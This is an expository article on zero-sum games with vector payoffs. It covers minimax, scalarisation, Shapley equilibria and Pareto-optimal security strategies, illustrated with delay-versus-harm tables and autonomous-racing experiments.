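# Trading performance against safety in games with an adversary

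## How a choice with two goals becomes a game against an opponent

A game with vector payoffs is a mathematical model of conflict in which every outcome has several numbers, one for each thing a player cares about, instead of a single total. Engineers, economists and military analysts use these models when a decision maker has two goals, usually some form of performance and some form of safety, and someone or something else can spoil either of them. For example, a convoy has to arrive soon and intact, and a factory robot has to work fast without hitting anyone. Anand, Shashishekhar and colleagues explain in *A survey of solution concepts in multicriteria games* (1995) that the subject combines game theory, in which several decision makers each pursue one goal, with multicriteria optimisation, in which one decision maker pursues several. The tidiest result in game theory no longer holds when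 the two are combined.

### A single goal first

A controller picks a row of a table and an opponent picks a column, neither seeing the other's pick. The number in each cell is the controller's loss, say in hours of delay.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 1 |

The game is zero-sum, so every hour the controller loses counts as an hour gained by the opponent. The worst-case loss is four hours for row 1 and three for row 2, so a controller who must commit to one row should choose row 2.

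The controller can do better by choosing at random, playing row 1 with probability p and row 2 otherwise. The expected loss is then 3(1 − p) against column 1 and 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p against column 2. The first falls as p rises and the second grows, so the worst case is smallest where they are equal, at p = 1/3, where both are 2. Playing row 1 a third of the time therefore holds the average delay to two hours whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy, and a single fixed action a pure strategy. Dantzig notes in *Constructive Proof of the Min-Max Theorem* (1956) that in most games, a player who never mixes does worse than they could.

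The opponent can do the same sum. Tossing a fair coin between the columns makes either row cost two hours on average, so no cleverness on the controller's part can bring the delay below two. The controller can promise no more than 2, the opponent can promise no less than 2, and that shared number is the value of the game. It is not obvious that the two promises should always meet. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, the mathematician Émile Borel suspected that some games have no value even when the players may mix. John von Neumann settled the matter in 1928 with the minimax theorem, which covers every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

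min over p of max over q of v(p, q) = max over q of min over p of v(p, q)

Here p and q are the two players' lotteries and v is the controller's expected loss. On the left the controller commits first and the opponent replies; on the right the opponent commits first. Since the two sides are equal, neither player gains from hearing the other's lottery in advance when both play well. Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (2010), put the theorem in a form that will be useful later. For any ceiling on the loss, if the controller could stay under it by replying to each lottery the opponent might announce, then some single lottery stays under it against all of them, even if the opponent announces nothing.

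The guarantee covers only the average, so any one play can still take four hours. It also assumes that the opponent knows the odds but not the result of the draw. An opponent who sees the row before choosing the column will choose the worst cell in that row every time. The one-third lottery then takes 10/3 hours on average, which is worse than always playing row 2.

### An opponent who may be nobody

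Nothing in that arithmetic depends on the opponent being a person. A gust of wind or a faulty sensor reading can also turn a good action into a bad outcome, and control engineers put such things into their models as a second player. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) uses a common form of the set-up:

next state = f(present state, action, disturbance)

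The controller has only bounds on the disturbance, not its actual value. Finding the action that does best under the worst disturbance within those bounds is the same computation as solving a zero-sum game against an opponent who picks the disturbance. *Adversarial Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Robust Optimal Safe Predefined-Time Stabilization* (2025) describes H-infinity control, a large branch of control theory, as a game of this kind, in which the controller minimises a cost function and the disturbance maximises it. The opponent need not be a real adversary, since Anand and colleagues list the damping of buildings in earthquakes among the uses of worst-case design, along with filters and controllers.

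*Out of Control*, a 2025 paper on control theory and AI alignment, uses one symbol for either a disturbance, such as the weather, or an intelligent adversary. When an adversary is working to raise the cost that the controller is trying to lower, the problem becomes a differential game (a game played in continuous time). The shared symbol hides the fact that an adversary, unlike the weather, can study the controller to look for its weak point and has aims of its own, which may or may not include doing harm. A worst-case guarantee holds against both, provided the bounds are right, but against the weather it may protect against something that hardly ever happens.

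Sometimes the opponent is only a mathematical device. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) starts from a control problem with random noise, a risk-averse controller and no opponent. The best policy is the same as the controller's policy in a zero-sum game against an "auxiliary adversary" that is penalized for strong disturbances. Raising the risk parameter lowers the penalty, so the adversary creates stronger disturbances and the controller becomes more cautious. The adversary's strength therefore reflects the designer's caution. Planning for the worst case is also only one option. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) had already compared various criteria for play against an indifferent world.

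### Two numbers in each cell

With harm added, each entry in the table is a pair of numbers. The pairs come from a running example in *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (Hamel and Löhne, 2017), where the numbers have no assigned meaning. Here, the first is hours lost and the second is units of harm, and less of each is better for the controller.

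| (time lost, harm) | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Row 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

Each pair is a vector payoff. When the controller chooses its row by lottery, it averages each number separately, so playing each row half the time against column 1 gives an average payoff of (1.5, 0.5).

Pairs cannot always be ranked. One outcome Pareto-dominates another if it is no worse on any objective and better on at least one. The outcome (0, 0) dominates the other three cells, and (3, 1) and (1, 3) each dominate (4, 4). But neither (3, 1) nor (1, 3) dominates the other, because one is slower and the other is more harmful. The Pareto frontier is the set of available outcomes that no other available outcome dominates. From any outcome on the frontier, one objective can be improved only by worsening another.

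Suppose the controller knows that the opponent will play column 1. Row 1 gives (0, 0) and row 2 gives (3, 1), so the controller plays row 1. But that choice is safe only if the opponent does play column 1. A hostile opponent who expects row 1 switches to column 2, and the result is (4, 4), the worst cell in the table for both delay and harm. Row 2 avoids that result, but it lets the opponent decide whether the controller suffers mostly delay or mostly harm.

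In this table, speed and safety conflict only when the controller doesn't know the opponent's odds and has to hedge. Suppose the controller knows that the opponent plays column 1 with probability q. Row 1 then gives an expected delay and an expected harm of 4(1 − q) each, while row 2 gives an expected delay of 1 + 2q and an expected harm of 3 − 2q. Row 1 is better on both goals when q is above one half, and row 2 is better on both when q is below one half. At exactly one half, every choice gives (2, 2). If q is unknown, the controller minimizes worst-case expected delay by playing row 1 a third of the time, as before, but minimizes worst-case expected harm by never playing it, because column 2 is always the more harmful column and row 2 is less harmful against it.

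### Why not convert harm into hours?

If harm could be converted into hours at a known rate, each pair would reduce to a single number and von Neumann's theorem would apply again. The founding paper on equilibria in these games, Shapley's *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs* (1956), considers payoffs made up of commodities such as men, ships and money whose relative values nobody can establish. It assumes that neither player has any prior opinion about which component matters more.

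The problem came from a military study. In a foreword to the paper's journal printing, Shapley and Rigby (1959) describe an operations-research group that had to analyse combat in which one side was moving forces and the other was trying to delay them. Each pair of plans produced a delay and losses to the moving side. Both would matter in the battle that followed, so some rate of exchange between them had to exist. The group tried to estimate it and failed completely. The analysts then assumed several more or less arbitrary weightings and solved the game under each, which the foreword calls "a rather unsatisfactory expedient".

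The analysts kept the numbers apart because they didn't know how to weigh them against each other, though they were confident that a weighting existed and would have been happy to use it. This is a stronger reason than a general dislike of weighing safety against other goals. Shapley and Rigby also accept that a vector payoff marks a question the modeller has failed to answer, so one should not expect a solution as clean as the one for a single payoff.

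### Why the game may have no single value

Without an exchange rate, the controller has only a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Hamel and Löhne show how little this ranking settles in the example. Against column 1, a lottery with probability p on row 1 costs (3(1 − p), 1 − p), so a larger p is better on both objectives. Against column 2, it costs (1 + 3p, 3 + p), so a larger p is worse on both. Given any two different lotteries, each is therefore better than the other against one of the columns. If one strategy counts as better only when it is at least as good against everything the opponent might do, the controller can't rule out any lottery. Hamel and Löhne reasonably find this unsatisfying, since leaning towards row 2 looks better from the table.

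The minimax theorem also fails here in a more exact sense. Suppose the controller would accept an average of at most two hours and at most three units of harm. It can guarantee the first limit by playing row 1 a third of the time, and the second by always playing row 2. It can meet both limits together only if it knows the opponent's odds in advance. If column 1 has a probability of at least one half, row 1 gives an average of at most two hours and two units of harm. If the probability is lower, row 2 gives an average of under two hours and at most three units of harm.

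Without advance notice of the opponent's odds, no lottery meets the target. Only p = 1/3 keeps the delay to two hours against both columns, and at p = 1/3 the harm against column 2 is 10/3, which is too high. Advance notice didn't help in the single-payoff game, but with two objectives the controller needs it to meet the target.

Abernethy and colleagues make the same point with an even simpler example. Two players each name a number between 0 and 1, and the first wants the numbers to match. The first player can guarantee a match after hearing the second player's number, but not before.

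Blackwell gave a partial solution in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). If the game repeats, the controller can watch the running average and correct it. In the example, the controller plays row 2 when the average is over the target on harm alone, and plays row 1 with probability 1/3 when it is over on time alone. When the average is over on both, the controller plays the lottery that is best for a weighted sum of harm and time, with weights proportional to the two overruns. In the long run, this drives the average to the target against any opponent, so the target is called an approachable set. Blackwell proved that every closed convex target (one with no dents or holes, and with its boundary included) is approachable if the controller could reach it with advance notice of the opponent's play.

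The guarantee applies to long-run averages, so it is of little use to someone who plays once. Separate guarantees also don't always combine as they do here. In *Simultaneous Blackwell Approachability and Applications to Multiclass Omniprediction* (2026), Hu, Tian and Yang construct an example of two targets that a player can approach individually but not together.

So a game with two objectives may have no single pair of numbers that can reasonably be called its value. Instead, Hamel and Löhne find that each player has many defensible strategies, whose worst cases cannot be ranked under the partial order.

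### Choices that follow one another

In most practical problems, people make a series of decisions, each of which changes the circumstances of the next. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability of moving to each possible next state given the present state and action. Earlier history doesn't matter because the present state already contains everything relevant. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, either an action or a probability for each action. In the plain MDP, the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards counting for less.

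A plain MDP has one goal and no opponent. If we record a harm alongside each reward, every policy has a vector payoff made up of its expected total reward and expected total harm. If an opponent can influence the transitions, within stated bounds, the process becomes a game. A policy then plays the role that a lottery over rows played in the table.

Researchers have handled the trade-off in four main ways. Scalarisation gives each objective a weight, adds the weighted objectives together and solves the resulting single-payoff game. A second approach avoids weights by calculating the worst delay and the worst harm that each strategy allows, then keeping the strategies whose pair of worst cases no other strategy improves on. A constrained MDP caps expected total harm and maximises expected reward under that cap. Safety-first methods start by finding the safe set, which *MADR* (2025) defines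 as the states from which the controller can guarantee to avoid failure over a set period against the worst disturbance. They then optimise performance using only actions that keep the system in that set.

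## Adding the objectives with weights

A controller with no exchange rate between delay and harm can simply choose one. It gives harm a weight α between 0 and 1, gives time the remaining 1 − α, and replaces every pair in the table with one number:

weighted loss = (1 − α) × hours lost + α × units of harm

Adding the objectives with weights, called weighted-sum scalarisation, turns the vector game back into an ordinary game with a single value. The controller can then find its best lottery by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. It chooses the row probabilities and a ceiling z so that z is as small as possible while the expected weighted loss is at most z in every column. Each column adds only one inequality, so large tables are manageable.

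Weighted sums are also the most common method. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) calls them the most popular way to handle several objectives in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy by trial and error. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2023) finds them throughout robotics, from self-driving cars to robot arms.

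The best argument for weights, though, is that they make the exchange rate explicit. A weight of α = 1/4 on harm means that one unit of harm counts for as much as a third of an hour, and a critic can object that this is too low. Planners who refuse to name a rate still have to choose between faster and safer plans, and their choices usually imply a rate that nobody has had the chance to dispute. Also, if every weight is positive, no available outcome dominates the one with the best weighted sum.

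### The two-by-two game with a weight on harm

With weight α on harm, the convoy-style table of delays and harms becomes:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Row 2 | 3 − 2α | 1 + 2α |

If the controller plays row 1 with probability p, its expected weighted loss is (1 − p)(3 − 2α) against column 1 and 1 + 2α + p(3 − 2α) against column 2. As in the single-payoff game, the worst case is smallest where the two are equal:

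p = (2 − 4α) / (6 − 4α)

That is a valid probability only when α is at most 1/2. Substituting it into either expression gives a worst weighted loss of 2 for every such α. Above 1/2, column 2 gives the larger weighted loss even when p = 0, so the controller always plays row 2 and its worst weighted loss is 1 + 2α.

| Weight α on harm | One unit of harm counts as | Chance of row 1 | Worst weighted loss | (time lost, harm) against column 1 | (time lost, harm) against column 2 |
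|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 1/3 | 2 | (2, 0.67) | (2, 3.33) |
| 1/4 | 20 minutes | 1/5 | 2 | (2.4, 0.8) | (1.6, 3.2) |
| 1/2 | 1 hour | 0 | 2 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| 3/4 | 3 hours | 0 | 2.5 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |

The constant 2 comes from the opponent's fair coin toss between the columns, which gives (2, 2) whatever the controller does. Any two weights that sum to 1 turn (2, 2) into 2. While α is below 1/2, the coin toss is the worst the opponent can do. Once α passes 1/2, the opponent does more weighted damage by always playing column 2, and the loss rises with α. The result stays at (1, 3), so this increase reflects the greater weight on harm, not more harm to the convoy.

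The last two columns of the table show that a weighted sum of 2 guarantees little about either goal. At α = 1/4 the controller might lose 2.4 hours with little harm, or take 3.2 units of harm with a shorter delay, and the weighted sum is the same in both cases. The weight also gives a designer poor control over the controller's behaviour. The controller's play shifts gradually between α = 0 and α = 1/2, but raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 makes it no safer, because row 2 is already its least harmful option.

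### When each player has weights of its own

Treating the game as zero-sum, with one weighted number in each cell, assumes that the opponent trades delay against harm at the same rate as the controller. Predictions of what will happen depend on this assumption, but the controller's guarantee does not, because it holds against every column whatever the opponent's motives.

Shapley worked out the general case. His solution is an equilibrium, a pair of lotteries in which neither player can do better by changing only its own lottery. With vector payoffs, "better" can have two meanings, so there are two kinds of equilibrium. In a strong equilibrium, neither player can improve one objective without worsening another. In a weak equilibrium, neither player can improve all of its objectives at once, but a player may be able to improve one without worsening the others.

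By his theorem, the strong equilibria of a vector game are exactly the ordinary equilibria of the single-payoff games in which each player's payoff is a weighted sum of the objectives, with its own strictly positive weights. For weak equilibria, some of a player's weights may be zero, but not all.

One half of the proof shows that a player's lottery is undominated if it minimises a sum with positive weights, given the opponent's lottery. Any lottery that was at least as good on every objective and better on one would have a smaller sum. The other half shows that every undominated lottery minimises such a sum. With the opponent's lottery fixed, the average outcomes that a player can reach by mixing its actions form a convex polygon (or its equivalent in more dimensions). One can draw a downward-sloping line through any undominated point of the polygon so that the whole polygon lies on one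 side, and the slope of that line gives the weights. The two players face different polygons, so their lines may have different slopes, which is why the theorem needs separate weights for each player.

Giving both players the same weights produces a zero-sum game, which always has a solution, so at least one equilibrium exists. But this method finds only some of the equilibria. Shapley notes that finding them all requires trying different weights for each player, and the resulting games are no longer zero-sum.

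The two-by-two game shows how much this can matter. Suppose the opponent puts weight β on harm while the controller keeps α. If β is below 1/2, then in the only equilibrium the opponent plays each column with probability 1/2 and the controller plays row 1 with probability (2 − 4β)/(6 − 4β), for an average of (2, 2). If β is above 1/2, the opponent always plays column 2, the controller plays row 2, and the result is (1, 3). The equilibrium depends on β but not on α, because delay and harm never favour different rows once the opponent's odds are known.

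A controller that cares only about time can limit its average delay to two hours by playing its worst-case lottery. If it knew that the opponent wanted only to cause harm, it could play row 2 every time and lose one hour. But if it were wrong about that, the opponent could play column 1 and delay it by three hours. An equilibrium of this kind predicts how two players who know each other's aims will play, and, as Hamel and Löhne stress, it doesn't protect either of them against the worst case.

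The forecasts are also hard to list. Nishizaki reports in *Nondominated equilibrium solutions of multiobjective two-person nonzero-sum games* that H. W. Corley reduced the search to a standard type of optimisation problem with the weights as parameters. But there are infinitely many weights to try, and Corley, as quoted by Hamel and Löhne, wrote of "the impossible task of solving all possible scalarizations".

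### Where the weights come from

Shapley's theorem shows that every equilibrium can be obtained with suitable weights, but it does not show how to choose them. Practitioners have moved less far than one might hope from the military analysts' arbitrary weights.

Wilde and colleagues explain that in work on robots that interact with people, the robot often learns its weights from human feedback, such as demonstrations or choices between two routes. A sum is convenient for this because its structure keeps the learning problem simple. Otherwise, engineers tune the weights by repeatedly running the planner and adjusting them until the behaviour looks right. This considerably weakens the argument that a weighted sum makes the exchange rate between objectives explicit. A tuned weight reflects what produced acceptable behaviour in the situations the engineers happened to test, and it may be a poor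 measure of how bad they think a collision is. It also depends on units. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies the time term by sixty, so the engineers have to tune again.

Other proposals require different judgements. In Nishizaki's account, Milan Zeleny suggested picking the strategy whose result lies closest to an ideal point that has the best value of every objective, and W. D. Cook suggested setting a goal for each objective and minimising a weighted sum of the shortfalls. Zeleny's method still needs a common scale for measuring distance, and Cook's needs goals as well as weights. Methods that cap average harm let an algorithm adjust the weight on harm, known as a Lagrange multiplier, until the cap is met.

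Even with the right weights, a program that has to learn its policy can perform poorly, mainly because of how it is trained. Training usually takes small steps in whichever direction most improves the weighted sum. Gu and colleagues point out that one objective may change on a much larger scale than the others and dominate every step, or that two objectives may conflict, so that progress on one undoes progress on the other. They also acknowledge evidence that plain weighted sums can be competitive with more elaborate methods.

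### A middle course that no weights single out

The main objection to weights is that some outcomes cannot be selected with any choice of weights. *Vector Cost Bimatrix Games with Applications to Autonomous Racing* (Toaz and Bopardikar, 2025) illustrates this with two vehicles whose paths may cross. Each vehicle has three trajectories, from cautious (1) to aggressive (3). The first number in each cell is the row vehicle's competitive cost, which is negative when that vehicle gains on its rival, and the second is a safety cost that both vehicles share.

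| (competitive cost, safety cost) | Rival plays 1 | Rival plays 2 | Rival plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory 1 | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Trajectory 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 2) | (1, 3) |
| Trajectory 3 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 3) | (0, 4) |

In every column, each step down the table lowers the competitive cost by one and raises the safety cost by one, so the middle trajectory's costs are the average of its neighbours' costs. If competition has the larger weight, each step down lowers the weighted sum, and the vehicle chooses trajectory 3. If safety has the larger weight, it chooses trajectory 1. With equal weights all three tie, so no weights make the middle trajectory the unique choice.

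Toaz and Bopardikar regard trajectory 2 as the logical choice for both vehicles, but this is open to doubt because two cautious vehicles would get (0, 0), the same relative position with no danger, and any weights that lean towards safety lead both to that outcome. The case for trajectory 2 is stronger when the rival is aggressive. Against a rival on trajectory 3, the choices are (2, 2), (1, 3) and (0, 4), and a designer may well want to avoid both giving way completely and taking the maximum risk.

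But such a designer doesn't trade danger for progress at a constant rate. They accept one extra unit of danger for one unit of progress, then refuse the next unit on the same terms. The costs in the table leave out this preference, and weights can select the middle trajectory once the costs include it. For example, if the three trajectories added 0, 1 and 3 to the safety cost instead of 0, 1 and 2, the middle one would be the unique choice whenever competition's weight was between one and two times safety's.

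Tossing a coin between trajectories 1 and 3 gives the same average costs as always taking trajectory 2. Someone who prefers the certainty of trajectory 2 cares about more than averages, and a weighted sum of averages can't express that preference.

### Taking the largest weighted cost

Weighted-maximum scalarisation, also called Chebyshev scalarisation, multiplies each cost by its weight and then keeps only the largest product:

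weighted maximum = max(w₁ × cost 1, w₂ × cost 2)

The planner picks the option for which this number is smallest, so only the worst-performing objective affects the choice. Because this can leave ties, Wilde and colleagues add a very small multiple of the plain sum, which rules out options that are needlessly bad on the other objectives.

The method needs costs that are never negative. In the vehicle game, measuring each cost from the best value in its column gives (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) for the three trajectories. With both weights equal to 1, the largest weighted costs are 2, 1 and 2, so the middle trajectory is best. It remains optimal as long as neither weight is more than twice the other.

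In that game the middle option lies on the line between its neighbours. If its costs were (1.1, 1.1), it would lie slightly behind the line. Neither neighbour would dominate it, yet no choice of weights would make it even tie for the lowest weighted sum. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search* (Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must trade path length against closeness to obstacles. A path between the obstacles may be a sensible compromise, but a weighted sum can't find it. A weighted maximum can reach every Pareto-optimal option with some choice of weights.

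This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, which allows lotteries. Mixing the two neighbours gives an average of (1, 1), which dominates (1.1, 1.1), so mixing fills in the dent in the frontier where the weighted sum can't select any point. The objection therefore applies to a decision maker who must commit to one action or who dislikes gambling between extremes.

Kalavadia and colleagues also show that, with n objectives, the option that minimises the weighted sum has a weighted maximum at most n times the lowest possible under the same weights. This is because the maximum of a set of non-negative terms is never larger than their sum, and the sum is never larger than n times the maximum. The vehicle game reaches this limit. With equal weights, options tie on the sum, and a planner that breaks the tie in favour of either extreme gets a maximum of 2 when 1 was available.

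Minimising the weighted maximum can take more computing time than minimising a weighted sum. For continuous paths, the planner can add a ceiling t, require every weighted objective to stay below it and minimise t, which is not fundamentally harder than minimising a sum. On a discrete network of roads or grid points, the weighted-sum problem is an ordinary shortest-path problem, while the weighted maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. Finding the weighted sum that best imitates a given weighted maximum is also NP-hard. Kalavadia and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by repeatedly removing a stretch of the path and replanning it using a weighted sum with new weights. Their search is ten to a hundred times faster than earlier weighted-maximum planners and finds solutions of comparable quality, but it doesn't guarantee the best path.

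### A racing test

Toaz and Bopardikar use a different method to find a compromise between the objectives. Their vehicle first predicts its rival's action by assuming that the rival minimises its own worst-case weighted cost. It then lists the trajectories that are Pareto-optimal against that action and not the worst on either objective. Next, it looks for the smallest change to its competitive costs that would make one of these trajectories its best worst-case choice, and would make that trajectory and the rival's predicted action the only equilibrium. If no change works, it weights the objectives instead.

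In the vehicle game with an aggressive rival, the method subtracts half a point from the cost of the middle trajectory and adds just over half a point to the cost of the aggressive one. The middle trajectory then has the lower cost by about a millionth of a point. The rule against extremes determines the choice, and the method adjusts the costs to match. That rule also excludes trajectory 1, the safest choice, because it is the worst for competition. The protection against bad outcomes depends on the rival doing what the vehicle predicted.

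The test was a simulated race in which a faster attacker tried to pass a slower defender. At each turn, each car chose one of nine trajectories, which combined braking, holding speed or accelerating with steering left, right or straight. Each pairing ran 100 races from the same starting positions.

| Attacker's method | Defender's method | Passes | Collisions | Attacker off track | Attacker's time in the lead |
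|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Weights | 38 | 55 | 11 | 64% |
| Vector | Weights | 27 | 21 | 39 | 58% |
| Weights | Vector | 31 | 47 | 33 | 62% |

When the attacker switched to the vector method, collisions fell by 62%, far too large a drop to be chance. Toaz and Bopardikar describe the loss of performance as minimal. That is fair for time in the lead and for distance, which fell from 1.61 laps to 1.51, but hard to accept for passes, which were the attacker's whole task and fell by 29%. With 100 races, some of the drop in passes could be chance.

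The excursions off the track are a bigger problem for the claim. They rose from 11 to 39, so collisions and excursions together fell only from 66 to 60. Toaz and Bopardikar reply that many excursions happened in the middle of a pass, when the car had to either leave the track or hit its rival, and that they had deliberately set a lower penalty for leaving the track. Swerving off is usually better than crashing, but they still chose by hand how much less an excursion counts than a collision. The vector method keeps competition separate from safety, but it still uses a weighted sum to combine the two dangers within safety.

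The comparison also used only one set of weights. Toaz and Bopardikar tuned them by watching the car, and concede that the result favoured competition over safety. Heavier safety weights might also have prevented many of the 55 collisions, but the experiment can't show whether the car would then have made fewer passes than it did with the vector method. The vector method found a solution only 49.15% of the time, so the "vector" car used weights for about half of its decisions.

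### A second test over many weights

A follow-up partly addresses the complaint about a single set of weights. In *Vector Cost Behavioral Planning for Autonomous Robotic Systems with Contemporary Validation Strategies*, Toaz, Goss and colleagues (2025) separated the costs into progress, staying on the track and distance from the rival. They ran 500 races for each method, using 125 combinations of weights and four starting positions. The vector method produced 448 passes, compared with 318 for the weighted method, and the car left the track in 50 races rather than 120. Neither method caused a collision, but the minimum distance from the rival averaged 3.9 metres with the vector method and 2.6 with the weighted one.

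These results are better, and this time the vector method didn't trade passing for safety. But they mostly measure how well each method copes with badly chosen weights. The grid included combinations with almost no weight on progress. A weighted planner that hangs back under those settings is following its weights, whereas the vector method bases its adjusted costs on progress whatever the weights are. Counting every missed pass as a failure therefore favours the vector method. That robustness is useful to an engineer who doesn't trust the tuning, but the test doesn't compare the vector method with a well-tuned weighted sum.

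The method also needed suitable cost functions. With linear ones for the three objectives, it fell back on weights almost every time, so Toaz and colleagues replaced two of them with smooth curves that rise gradually near the rival and away from the centre of the track. Both methods used the new cost functions, and the weighted car, which had often collided in the earlier experiment, finished all 500 races without a collision. The two experiments differ in other ways too, so the new functions may not explain all of the improvement, but their shape may matter as much as the method that combines them.

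## Guaranteeing a worst case for each objective separately

A controller can calculate the worst case for hours and for harm separately, even if it has no figure for how many hours a unit of harm is worth. Ghose and Prasad base a solution on these worst cases in *Solution Concepts in Two-Person Multicriteria Games* (1989). Unlike the vector method in the racing experiments, their solution doesn't require a forecast of what the opponent will do.

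The security level of a strategy on one objective is the highest expected loss that the opponent could cause on that objective if it cared about nothing else. In the two-by-two game of delays and harms, a controller that plays row 1 with probability p has these security levels:

worst expected delay = max(3 − 3p, 1 + 3p)

worst expected harm = max(1 − p, 3 + p) = 3 + p

The first entry in each maximum comes from column 1 and the second from column 2. We don't need to check the opponent's lotteries over columns, because the result of a lottery is an average of the column results and so can't exceed the worse one.

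| Chance of row 1 | (time lost, harm) against column 1 | (time lost, harm) against column 2 | Security levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |
| 1/6 | (2.5, 0.83) | (1.5, 3.17) | (2.5, 3.17) |
| 1/3 | (2, 0.67) | (2, 3.33) | (2, 3.33) |
| 2/3 | (1, 0.33) | (3, 3.67) | (3, 3.67) |
| 1 | (0, 0) | (4, 4) | (4, 4) |

A strategy is a Pareto-optimal security strategy, or security strategy for short, if no other strategy improves one of its security levels without worsening another. In this game, the security strategies are the lotteries with p between 0 and 1/3. As p rises from 0 to 1/3, the guaranteed limit on delay falls from three hours to two, while the guaranteed limit on harm rises from 3 to 10/3. Above 1/3, both limits get worse.

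The controller still has to choose from this menu, and the choice still implies something about how much harm matters. But the menu makes the trade-off explicit, since each hour cut from the guaranteed delay adds a third of a unit to the guaranteed harm. A planner who doesn't know how to value harm in general may find it easy to judge whether that specific trade is worthwhile.

### Finding every security strategy

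The linear programme for a weighted loss had a single ceiling. With separate guarantees, each objective has its own. Puerto and Perea (2014), in *On two solution concepts in a class of multicriteria games*, set out this version, which Fernández and Puerto devised in 1996. For the two-by-two game, with ceilings T on time and H on harm, it is:

minimise (T, H) subject to

3 − 3p ≤ T and 1 + 3p ≤ T

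1 − p ≤ H and 3 + p ≤ H

0 ≤ p ≤ 1

Minimising a pair means finding all the feasible pairs in which neither ceiling can be lowered without raising the other. This is a linear multi-criteria optimisation problem, which standard software can solve. Each column adds one inequality per objective, so a game with ten columns and three objectives has only 30 inequalities, plus the conditions that make p a lottery.

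Ghose and Prasad's own method uses weights. They build a single-payoff game in which the opponent picks a separate column for each objective, and the controller's loss is the weighted sum. With ten columns and three objectives, the opponent has a thousand combinations. In the two-by-two game with weight α on harm, the opponent picks column 1 for time and column 2 for harm whenever p is at most 1/3, so the controller's loss is (1 − α)(3 − 3p) + α(3 + p). This falls as p increases if α is below 3/4 and rises if α is above it. At exactly 3/4, every lottery with p from 0 to 1/3 gives the same loss, so this one weighting yields all the security strategies.

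Ghose, in *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Pareto-Optimal Security Strategies* (1991), proved that a finite number of weightings is always enough, because the achievable guarantees, together with all worse ones, form a region with finitely many flat faces, and one set of weights covers each face. Corley, by contrast, thought the search for Shapley's equilibria was impossible. Ghose's weights are only used to compute the menu, and are different from the weights in an ordinary weighted sum. At α = 1/2, the controller should always play row 2 in the ordinary weighted game, but should play row 1 a third of the time in the game with separate columns.

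There is an even quicker method for two-by-two games. Acosta-Ortega and Rafels show in *Security Strategies and Equilibria in Multiobjective Matrix Games* that one can solve the game for each objective alone and, if the answers differ, take every lottery between them. Here the best lottery for time alone has p = 1/3, and the best for harm alone has p = 0.

In larger games, a mix of two security strategies may not itself be a security strategy. Acosta-Ortega and Rafels give a three-by-three example where the row player wants high payoffs. A 60–40 mix of the best lotteries for the two objectives guarantees about 0.46 on one and 1.38 on the other, but another lottery guarantees 0.47 and 1.42. Two planners who compromise by mixing their preferred strategies could therefore get a weaker guarantee than necessary on both objectives. Puerto, Fernández and Rodríguez-Chía extend the approach to Markov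 decision processes with two competing players, again using linear multi-criteria optimisation.

### A guarantee against losing

Ghose and Prasad were interested in combat games, a kind of pursuit problem in which either side may destroy the other. Each side prefers a win to a draw, a draw to mutual destruction, and mutual destruction to a loss. They give this example, with outcomes for the row player:

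| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | win | win | loss |
| Row 2 | draw | win | win |
| Row 3 | win | draw | win |

A player who picks row 2 or row 3 can't lose. If the player tosses a coin to choose between them, they win at least half the time and draw the rest. Using all three rows equally often raises the guaranteed chance of winning to 2/3, but it also introduces a chance of losing, which Ghose and Prasad put at 1/9.

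This figure is too low for a worst case because it assumes that the opponent also plays its three columns equally often. Against an opponent who always plays column 3, the player still wins two times in three, but loses all the other games instead of drawing some of them. The player therefore accepts a one-in-three risk of destruction to raise its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3. Calculating the worst case for losses separately, as Ghose and Prasad recommend for numerical payoffs, would have shown this risk.

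### A worst case that can't happen

In the combat example, the opponent can use the same column to minimize the player's chance of winning and maximize its chance of losing. In other games, the two worst cases can require different columns. If the controller in the two-by-two game always plays row 2, its security levels are (3, 3), but no reply by the opponent produces both. Column 1 gives 3 hours of delay and 1 unit of harm, column 2 gives 1 hour and 3 units, and any lottery over the columns gives something in between, so the two numbers always add up to 4. The security levels add up to 6 because they combine the delay from column 1 with the harm from column 2.

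This matters more because the menu exaggerates some dangers more than others. At p = 1/3, the guarantee of (2, 3.33) is exactly the result when the opponent plays column 2, so the menu makes row 2 look worse than it is by comparison. The offer of an hour less delay for a third of a unit more harm is misleading, because the controller doesn't get that trade against either column. Moving from row 2 to the one-third lottery changes the result against column 2 from (1, 3) to (2, 3.33), which is worse on both objectives. Against column 1, the result changes from (3, 1) to (2, 0.67), which is better on both.

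### Comparing whole sets of outcomes

Hamel and Löhne avoid the problem by keeping the whole set of average outcomes that a strategy allows. With two columns, this set is the line segment between the results of the two columns. One strategy is at least as good as another if every outcome it allows is no worse on either objective than some outcome the other allows.

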